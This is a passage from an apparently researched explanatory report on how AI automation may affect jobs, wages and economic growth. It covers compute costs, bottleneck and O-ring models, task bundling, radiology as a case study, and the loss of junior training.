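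Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms build separate systems. Full automation accounts for 2.4 of the 10.8 per cent at the scale of a single firm, but 95.8 of the 99.6 per cent at the scale of the whole economy. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether suppliers can sell the same system to nearly everyone.

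Developers of large language models already sell the same model across industries, so office work is closer to the economy-wide case. But firms may still have to adapt the model to their own work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the 2024 team, argues that this is often expensive even when a good general model exists. It also finds that the share of tasks worth automating grows linearly only if costs fall exponentially. Under the 2024 model, if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88 per cent of the pay for vision work. A supplier with little competition could charge more and slow the change.

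### Chips, electricity and an investment bust

How long computing power stays expensive depends partly on how fast chips improve. Thompson and colleagues show that annual performance gains in ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware was equivalent to a 45-fold increase. If both kinds of progress slowed, extra computing power would require a roughly proportional increase in spending.

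In the example, a person still does the task when each AI attempt uses $200 of compute, and AI breaks even at $120. If compute got 22 per cent cheaper each year, the rate Svanberg and colleagues assume, the price would reach $120 in a little over two years. If a dollar bought only 4 per cent more compute each year, it would take about thirteen years. A thirteen-year delay could be long enough for people well into their careers to retire, which would offset some of the disruption.

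The availability of electricity limits AI more than its price does. If a B200 with its share of servers and cooling draws two kilowatts, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 20 cents an hour, about 3 per cent of the $6.17 rent. Even a doubling of the electricity price would therefore barely affect the choice between AI and a person. But a data centre that can't get a grid connection can't run its chips at any price. New power lines and power stations would remove this limit, unless governments restrict data centres for other reasons.

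A collapse in AI investment could also slow the growth of compute. Flight warned in April that developers have to spend enormous sums now, while the gains from adoption may take decades to arrive. In August he added that investors can learn little from heavy use of today's chips about supply and demand several years ahead. If investors lost patience and construction stopped for two years, the growth of capacity would be delayed by about two years.

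A bust could at first speed up automation. Existing chips would keep working, and owners short of customers would rent them out for less, making more tasks worth automating. If the bust happened because firms had found little use for AI, automation would slow despite the cheaper chips. But Flight also considers a new model design that sharply reduces the compute needed for the same work. That could ruin the owners of data centres while accelerating the replacement of workers. Citadel Securities credits data centres with a recent pick-up in construction hiring, so either kind of bust would also eliminate construction jobs.

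### Why people might keep working, and for how much

Scarce compute could keep people in work even if AI did everything better. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that people have limited time and AI has limited compute, so using either for one task means giving up another.

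Suppose a given amount of compute can either produce $1,000 worth of research in a day or do the bookkeeping for five firms. In the same time, a person can do the bookkeeping for one firm and none of the research. Using AI for one firm's books takes a fifth of the day, in which it could have produced $200 worth of research. A person who charges less than $200 a day will therefore get the bookkeeping, even though AI is five times as fast. But if compute became so plentiful that another day of it added only $50 worth of research, the most the person could charge would fall to $10.

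The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in 2024 (Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*). In his repost of the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, not certain. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with horses, which still have a role in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor pay above any particular level. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall too low to live on. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do.)

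Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long-run result in a formal model. He is an economist at Yale and discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, AI can do any economically valuable work if it has enough compute, compute grows without limit, and markets are competitive. Wages then approach:

wage = *A* × compute needed to replicate the worker's skill

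*A* is the value of the output that one more unit of compute produces. Employers won't pay a person more than AI would cost for the same work. Some work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth the compute, but it will also pay less than AI would cost.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero because compute keeps growing and human labour doesn't. If replicating all human work would take 100 units of compute and the economy's computers provide another 100, labour gets half of all income. If the computers provide 900 units, labour gets a tenth, and if they provide 9,900, it gets a hundredth. Total wages are the same in all three cases, but output is fifty times as large in the last as in the first.

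That point could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes all the computers together equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even if capacity doubled every year, matching eight billion brains would take 16 to 23 years. This is only a rough guide, because AI may need much less compute than a brain for many kinds of work, in which case the labour share could fall much sooner.

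Restrepo also finds that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they produced before, and earn more. But this result applies only to the sum of wages, so some people could lose most of their pay while others gained. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would need land and energy too, and might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in this case, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation at all, so his result doesn't show that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation.

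Scarce compute makes the transition gentler in Restrepo's model. When a task is technically possible but too expensive to automate, AI takes it over gradually as compute becomes more plentiful, so people have time to move to other work. Total wages rise throughout, although people whose tasks AI is taking over see their pay fall for a while. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone develops an algorithm for it, and wages can drop suddenly. Thompson and colleagues expect both, with scarce compute delaying the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities delaying others.

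## Tasks that hold back the whole economy

Even if compute were cheap and everyone used AI, there would still be some limits on how much it could change an economy. A bottleneck, or weak link, is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output however fast other tasks improve. Suppose every architect in a country uses AI that draws up plans in a minute. Houses still take months to build because bricklayers work no faster than before. Unlike a diffusion lag, which ends once everyone has adopted a technology, a bottleneck remains until somebody finds a faster way to do the slow task.

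Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, gives the example of a car in which some parts could handle 300 miles an hour but others can't. The weaker parts determine how fast the car can go.

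### Why an unlimited supply of one task helps so little

Economists usually describe bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*α*₁*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *α*₂*Y*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + …)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y* is total output, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are how much of each task people or machines do. The weights *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on add up to one and show how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below one, every task is essential. Output is zero if any task is left undone, and even an unlimited amount of one task can't raise output beyond what the others allow.

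At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

*Y* = 1 / (*α*₁/*Y*₁ + *α*₂/*Y*₂ + …)

If today's amount of every task is set to 1, each weight equals that task's share of all costs, and output is also 1. If tasks that make up half of all costs become free and unlimited, their terms fall to zero and output is 1/0.5, or twice today's. If they make up 90 per cent of costs, output is 1/0.1, or ten times today's. At 2 per cent, output is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent.

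The average speed of a journey follows the same formula. Suppose a driver spends half an hour on the motorway and half an hour in town. Even if she could cover the motorway instantly, her average speed would only double, because she would still spend half an hour in town.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calculates that even infinite software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. The calculation holds every other task fixed, so it leaves out any new drugs or robots that the extra software might make possible.

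For any elasticity below one, making tasks with a share *s* of all costs free and unlimited raises output by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). The table shows the resulting output as a multiple of today's:

| Share of costs that becomes free | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
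| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The answer depends at least as much on the elasticity between tasks as on how much work AI takes over, and economists disagree about that elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

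The history of computers supports a value below one. Computers' share of income in US private business was about 3.7 per cent before the dot-com boom and 4.3 per cent at its height, but is only about 3 per cent now, although computing power has grown enormously since then. If computing could easily make up for other tasks, its share should have kept rising as it got cheaper. This is evidence about how much an economy gains from having more of one input, not about how many tasks AI will take over.

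### Slow growth without slow displacement

Bottlenecks can make the people who work at them rich. If tasks that account for half of all costs become free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises from 100 to 200. Competition pushes the price of the unlimited tasks to zero, so all 200 goes to whoever provides the remaining tasks, who earned 50 before. But workers get this money only if the remaining tasks need people. If the economy is short of land or energy instead, the owners of those resources get it.

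People whose tasks AI now does for free earn nothing until they find other work. Many would try to move into the bottleneck tasks, which would raise output further and lower the high pay for those tasks. The remaining harm depends on how many displaced workers can make such a move, for example from accountant to electrician, and how quickly.

Bottlenecks can therefore limit growth without limiting job losses, so modest growth figures do not prove that few people are losing work. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. (The formula gives this result at an elasticity of 0.2.) Spread over twenty years, the gain would add less than one percentage point a year to growth, even though every office worker had lost their job.

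The example also shows how hard compensation could be. If output starts at 100, the office workers lose 50 and everyone else's income rises from 50 to 119. The winners could fully compensate the losers, but doing so would take almost three quarters of their gains.

### Seventy years of automation

How long bottlenecks last depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but growth could become explosive if AI did all the work of producing both goods and new ideas. Their model took the pace of automation as given, while Jones and Tonetti try to measure it from US history.

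Jones and Tonetti used official figures on output, labour and capital for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017. These figures don't show which tasks machines took over, or when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for a sector that people could in principle do and that existed in 1950 as well as today. It then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

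Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over first have, on average, higher labour costs than the ones people keep. In support they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to play chess, so they are slow and expensive at the kind of work that is easiest for machines. This assumption lets Jones and Tonetti put an upper limit on how much productivity growth came from people getting better at their tasks.

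That limit is close to zero in private business. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, the sector would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), because the tasks that people still did would have held back the rest.

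These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the measured gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would become negative. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. The March version still relies on it, and they plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

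### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. They run this loop with two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. In the second scenario, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and take over about 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks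 always need people.

Once income becomes infinite, the model no longer describes a real economy, which would run short of energy or materials first. The date also needs some care, because the fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, which the United States has not sustained since then. A better reading is that growth would explode about forty years after machines everywhere began to improve as fast as computers have.

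A single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, largely explains why the two futures differ so much:

Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1−*σ*)) / *g*

Here *p* is how fast people get better at a task, *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth of output. If Φ is above 1, each round of automation speeds up the next by more than the last, and growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and that output initially grows by 3 per cent. This puts Φ just under 1 for private business, (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, and at about 2 for computers, (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3.

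The slow future is therefore very close to the dividing line. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be (0.5 + 1.7/0.5)/3, or 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth in the slow future would still head towards 19 per cent a year, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see it get there.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If people always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the pace at which people improve, and all income goes to labour. If machines can do everything, all income eventually goes to capital. The bottleneck therefore offsets the loss of labour income in the first case but only delays it in the second. In the slow simulation, the growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people couldn't use growth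 figures to tell which outcome to expect.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they have changed with each version. The January draft projected output 19 per cent above its old trend by 2060, and the March version lowered that to 13 per cent. Slides from a talk Jones gave in May show slightly faster growth in the slow future. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the fast future reaches 13 per cent by 2040 and that the elasticity is now 0.2. The overall pattern of slowly accelerating growth has not changed.

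Bottlenecks don't always keep growth low for decades, though. Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, use the same kind of production function in their scenarios. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030 because AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. They assume this pace of automation to see what would follow, whereas Jones and Tonetti estimate theirs from the past. The two papers' growth figures therefore differ more than their accounts of how bottlenecks work.

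### Could AI break the pattern?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it describes AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. Their incentive to do so grows as other tasks get cheaper, because a machine that could do the remaining task becomes more valuable. At an elasticity of 0.5, a task that accounts for a tenth of all costs earns 10 out of an income of 100. Once the other tasks are free, it earns all of an income of 1,000.

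The historical pace of automation probably already reflects some effort to remove bottlenecks, since firms have always had the most to gain from automating their most expensive tasks. But no past bottleneck has offered nearly as large a reward as one that holds back the whole economy. People who work on such tasks could be very well paid, but the reward for automating the tasks also puts their jobs at risk. Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13* describes research suggesting that these workers may face the highest risk of automation.

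Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI while the rest of science moves at its usual pace. But research has its own bottlenecks. An AI system might design a thousand experiments overnight, but a laboratory would still need weeks to grow the cells for each one. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold it back. They acknowledge leaving out some of the feedback between research and automation, so this figure is probably too low.

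Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, a third input alongside people and machines. Investment could increase their number much faster than the human population grows, which might remove the main drag on growth. However, in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already fully replace people at any task they can do. Digital workers would make a big difference only if they could do the tasks that still require people, and even a large number of them can't do physical work such as bricklaying.

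That makes robots central to the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Energy and other physical limits, rather than a shortage of human labour, would then hold back growth. This would matter a great deal to workers, because a shortage of energy would not raise the wages of people whom robots can replace.

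Bayesian Investor bases this forecast on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the same pattern will extend to physical work. This is a large extrapolation, since progress on computer tasks is weak evidence about robots, which also need reliable hands and have to be manufactured. But if capable robots do arrive, Jones and Tonetti's slow future would be wrong for the reason Bayesian Investor gives, whatever the elasticity.

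The most general objection is that the model's numbers come from a past without modern AI. The data end between 2017 and 2023, and Coey argues that AI may change how productive research is, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones has a good historical reply. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet each transformed daily life, but US income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so a forecast that any of them would break this trend would have been wrong. Conversable Economist adds that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at that pace.

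This record is a reason to expect slow change, but it can't rule out a technology that removes bottlenecks faster than earlier ones did. Jones and Tonetti try to allow for that in their fast simulation, which speeds up machines everywhere but leaves out the changes to research that Coey has in mind. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

### More code, but not many more releases

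Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does much of the coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

The weak-link formula can roughly reproduce these figures. Suppose coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level, everything else stays the same and the elasticity is 0.5. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if coding accounts for about 36 per cent of the cost of a release, since 1/(0.36/2.8 + 0.64) is 1.3. The other 64 per cent of the cost would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. If that work didn't increase, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent.

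Other explanations also fit. Some of the extra code may have little value, or firms may need a few more years to reorganise how they review and test software, which would make the gap partly a diffusion lag. A lag would close as firms reorganise around today's tools, whereas a reviewing bottleneck would last until AI can review code reliably by itself. The weak response of downloads suggests that people's limited time to try new software is another constraint, which faster programming can't remove.

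The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument about the economy as a whole, pointing to slow-moving sectors and to steps such as clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait eight years. Regulators could cut some of that time, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years has to last five years. AI could propose many more drugs, but hospitals would need enough doctors and volunteers to test them.

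When fast-improving goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work that improves slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Care and teaching could therefore provide a growing share of jobs, if people still do most of that work and displaced workers can move into it.

Bottlenecks give much less protection against deliberate harm. AI has to strengthen nearly all of an economy's weak links to make it much richer, but an attacker needs to break only one. Jones warns that somebody could use AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That could happen long before AI raised national income much.

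## When automating part of a job raises the value of the rest

A single job can have bottlenecks too. A lawyer's advice is worth little if she has misunderstood what her client wants, however well she has researched the law. If AI does the research, she can spend more time with the client, and her advice may improve enough that she can charge more for it. But her firm might decide that it needs only half as many lawyers.

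### Four tasks and one worker

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The more time she spends on a task, the better she does it. The quality of the whole job is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so doing one task badly lowers the quality of the whole job. A firm can rent machines that do a task at a fixed quality, which gives the worker more time for the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

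In a simplified example, a worker's job has four tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of her time she spends on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so if she spends a quarter of her time on each task, output is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/256. If machines take over two of the tasks at the same quality, 1/4, and she spends half her time on each of the other two, output rises to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/64, four times as much. The machines are no better than she was, so the whole gain comes from the extra time she spends on her remaining tasks. If machines of this quality also took over those two tasks, she would add nothing, and output would fall back to 1/256.

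Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the general version. With the worker's time and productivity both set to 1, the formula is:

output = *q*^*k* × (1/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is how many of them machines do, and *q* is the quality of the machines. If machines do everything, output is simply *q*^*n*. For a job with four tasks, the table shows output as a multiple of what the worker produces alone:

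| Tasks done by machines | *q* = 1/4 | *q* = 1/2 | *q* = 3/4 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Two | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
| Three | 4 | 32 | 108 | 256 |
| All four | 1 | 16 | 81 | 256 |

The table reproduces Gans and Goldfarb's three main results. One is that automating a task changes the gain from automating the next. If one unit of output is what the worker produces alone, then at a machine quality of 1/2 the first machine adds 3.7 units, the second 11.3 and the third 16. A firm that assessed each task separately would underestimate what the machines could do together.

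Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose each machine costs 8 units to rent. At a quality of 1/2, one machine adds less than its rent. Two add 15 units but cost 16, while three add 31 and cost 24, so the firm rents three. It would rent none at a quality of 0.46 but three at 0.47, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large change in a job.

Partial automation can also raise pay. If machines cost nothing to rent, the firm would pay the worker at most the difference between output with her and output from machines alone. That maximum is 1 unit before any automation, and it rises to 3 units at a machine quality of 1/4, 16 at 1/2 and 27 at 3/4. It falls to zero at a quality of 1, when a machine does the last task as well as she can. So she could become more valuable for years as machines improve, and then lose her job quickly. Her actual wage could be much lower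 than this maximum if many other people can do the remaining tasks.

### Why adding up exposed tasks can mislead

Exposure measures usually count the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The job in the example is 50 per cent exposed when machines can do two of its four tasks. The other two tasks still need a person, and her work on them is worth more than before, so the number of workers need not fall by half. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when tasks are complements.

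The argument is more convincing for the value of each worker than for the number of workers. If customers wanted only as much output as before, one worker could now do the work of four, and three quarters of the workers would lose their jobs, a larger share than you would expect from the exposure figure. Workers do better when extra output means a better service, such as more careful legal advice, and customers are willing to pay for it.

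Imas adds that a firm gains most from automating the last task in a job, because it can't save the whole wage until then. If a $10 million system automates one task out of twenty, the firm must still pay a worker to do the other nineteen. If those nineteen are already automated, the same system eliminates the job. Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers and warehouse staff, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, who are more exposed to AI. But the number of tasks depends on how finely one divides the work. A driver also inspects the truck and deals with breakdowns, and the job's survival depends on whether somebody else could do those things more cheaply.

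AI can even take over a task that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. Suppose a job has three steps and each check takes ten minutes. AI gets the first and third steps right 90 per cent of the time, but the middle step only 80 per cent. Whenever a check finds a mistake, AI tries again.

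Checking AI's work on the middle step alone would take a worker 12.5 minutes on average, while doing the step herself would take ten. But she would then have to check AI's work on the steps before and after it separately, which would bring her total to about 32 minutes. If AI does all three steps, it succeeds 65 per cent of the time, and she spends about 15 minutes on checks. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step too.

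Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does fewer of the exposed steps when they are scattered through a job. A language model supplied the order of the steps for most occupations, but the results are similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. A job is therefore safer if the steps that need a person are spread through it, because they break up the sequences of steps that AI could do.

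### When a bundle of tasks holds together

Employers can also split a job, giving some tasks to AI and the rest to fewer or cheaper people. In a model of a job with two tasks, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish weak bundles, which a firm can split, from strong bundles, which it can't. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and workers do only the other, so the firm needs fewer workers unless sales grow enough. In a strong bundle, the worker keeps the whole job and AI helps her do it better.

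In a talk at Princeton, Garicano listed what can make a bundle strong:

- People may have to do the tasks at the same time, as when a teacher explains something while watching whether the class understands.
- One task may provide knowledge that another needs. A doctor who has examined a patient can often make more sense of the scan.
- An employer may be able to judge only the combined result. If a patient gets worse, a hospital may not know whether the diagnosis or the treatment was at fault, so it makes one doctor responsible for both.

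The same economists' book, *Messy Jobs* (2026), also emphasises judgement, human relationships and tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, explains why strong bundles can hide the effects of automation at first. Workers may keep doing some tasks AI could do because the practice makes them better at the tasks AI can't do. Automating the first few tasks then changes little, but the effect is much larger once the rest are automated.

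Strong bundles can become weak. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) models how employers choose between giving a whole job to one person and dividing it among several. If one person does everything, an expensive expert spends time on simple work. If several people share the work, each has to reconstruct what the previous one did. A machine with a standard interface tends to split a job, because people who don't know the case can operate it, while a machine whose operator needs to know the case can make a job broader. AI can also move tasks between jobs without automating any of them. For example, if it gives a reliable summary of a patient's history to whoever takes over, the hospital has less reason to keep every task with the same doctor.

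### Why pay can rise while jobs disappear

When AI removes part of a job, it changes who is qualified to do the rest. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automating the simpler tasks leaves a job that demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can then do the job. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) gives ride-hailing as an example of work that still employs people after technology has removed the need for expertise.

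Autor and Thompson test this on 303 US occupations, using job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measure the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Computers took over routine work from both bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks, but with opposite results. Bookkeeping clerks kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks were left with simpler work such as counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

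Higher pay for the people who remain in an occupation does not compensate those who leave or never get in. The combined hourly pay of all bookkeeping clerks (employment multiplied by the hourly wage) was about 5 per cent lower in 2018 than in 1980, so for the occupation as a whole, higher wages roughly offset the fall in employment. Expertise may not be the only reason the number of clerks fell. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that computers may also have let fewer clerks do all the bookkeeping that customers wanted.

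### Ten years of radiologists

Radiology is the most famous test of whether AI replaces people when it learns their main task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Gans, who was there, distinguishes this prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right, since AI models now beat radiologists on many benchmark tests, but hospitals are short of radiologists.

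*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, though part of that rise is inflation. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average of $571,000.

Complementarity is one possible explanation. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpretation, they would have 56 per cent more time for everything else. But a reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the study's total includes meals, as well as procedures that only some radiologists perform. Radiologists who mainly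 read scans probably spend more than half of their working time doing so.

However, AI has not yet taken over much of radiologists' work. Works in Progress cites an estimate that only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI in 2024. Most models detect a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital. Regulators and insurers also usually require a doctor to sign off. Radiologists' high pay is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if machines did read most scans.

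Demand for scans was growing long before modern AI. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27 per cent more productive with X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans, but nobody was laid off. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population has added to demand since then.

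The supply of radiologists grows slowly. The New Republic notes that training takes ten or eleven years after college, and the law firm Reed Smith writes that training places have not kept up with demand. A blog post by the company Marit Health reports that in 2015, the year before Hinton's remarks, only 3.8 per cent of final-year US medical students applied to radiology, the lowest share in 25 years. Slow growth in supply and the rising number of scans could together explain most of the shortage, even if AI had no effect. To isolate the effect of complementarity, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals that adopted AI at different times and track how their radiologists' work and pay changed.

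Older software for reading mammograms gives some reason to doubt the focus mechanism. By 2010, about 74 per cent of US mammograms went through this kind of software, which marked suspicious areas for the doctor. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while specialists without them found 68 per cent. Many doctors seem to have treated an unmarked image as safe. Gans and Goldfarb assume in their model that a machine leaves the worker's own skill and care unchanged, but the software seems to have made doctors less careful.

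Today's models are much better, but checking their output could use up the time they save. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI system that is more reliable than radiologists on average will make some mistakes a person wouldn't. A radiologist who has to look for those mistakes in every scan has little extra time for patients.

### Junior staff and the loss of training

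Complementarity can protect senior staff while their juniors lose work. A law partner who once gave a stack of contracts to a junior can now give it to AI and check the results herself. She still deals with the client, and her job may become more valuable. In Gans's model of task bundling, a bundle that protects the top job can also eliminate the less expert role below it.

But junior work is also how people learn to do senior work. Lawyers learn to advise clients by reviewing contracts for years, and consultants learn by doing the analysis behind other people's advice. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of learning and cites evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen sharply since late 2022 in white-collar occupations exposed to AI, while employment of older workers has held up.

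The damage from lost training could take a long time to appear. Suppose a law firm has 30 partners, one of whom retires each year, and a junior takes ten years to become a partner. If the firm stops hiring juniors today, it can still promote one a year for the next ten years, so automation looks like a pure gain during that time. After that the firm loses one partner a year, and 25 years from now it has only 15.

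Firms may let this happen because they don't receive the full benefit of training. A trained lawyer can take her skills to a competitor. In principle, juniors could pay for their training by accepting lower wages. Afrouzi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which a floor on junior pay prevents this, so firms automate too much. They argue that lower pay for one junior wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because one pay cut is too small to change how much any firm automates.

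In their own model, cheaper AI replaces beginners in existing tasks but also helps managers create new tasks from which beginners can learn. When people can learn a lot at work, the same economy can settle into one of two states. In one, beginners earn little, so firms have less reason to automate their work, and the beginners become skilled managers who create more tasks. In the other, beginners earn more, but firms automate most of their tasks and few people learn. Cheaper AI makes people better off in the first state and pushes learning towards zero in the second. Firms make about the same profit in both, so they have little reason to prefer the state with more learning.

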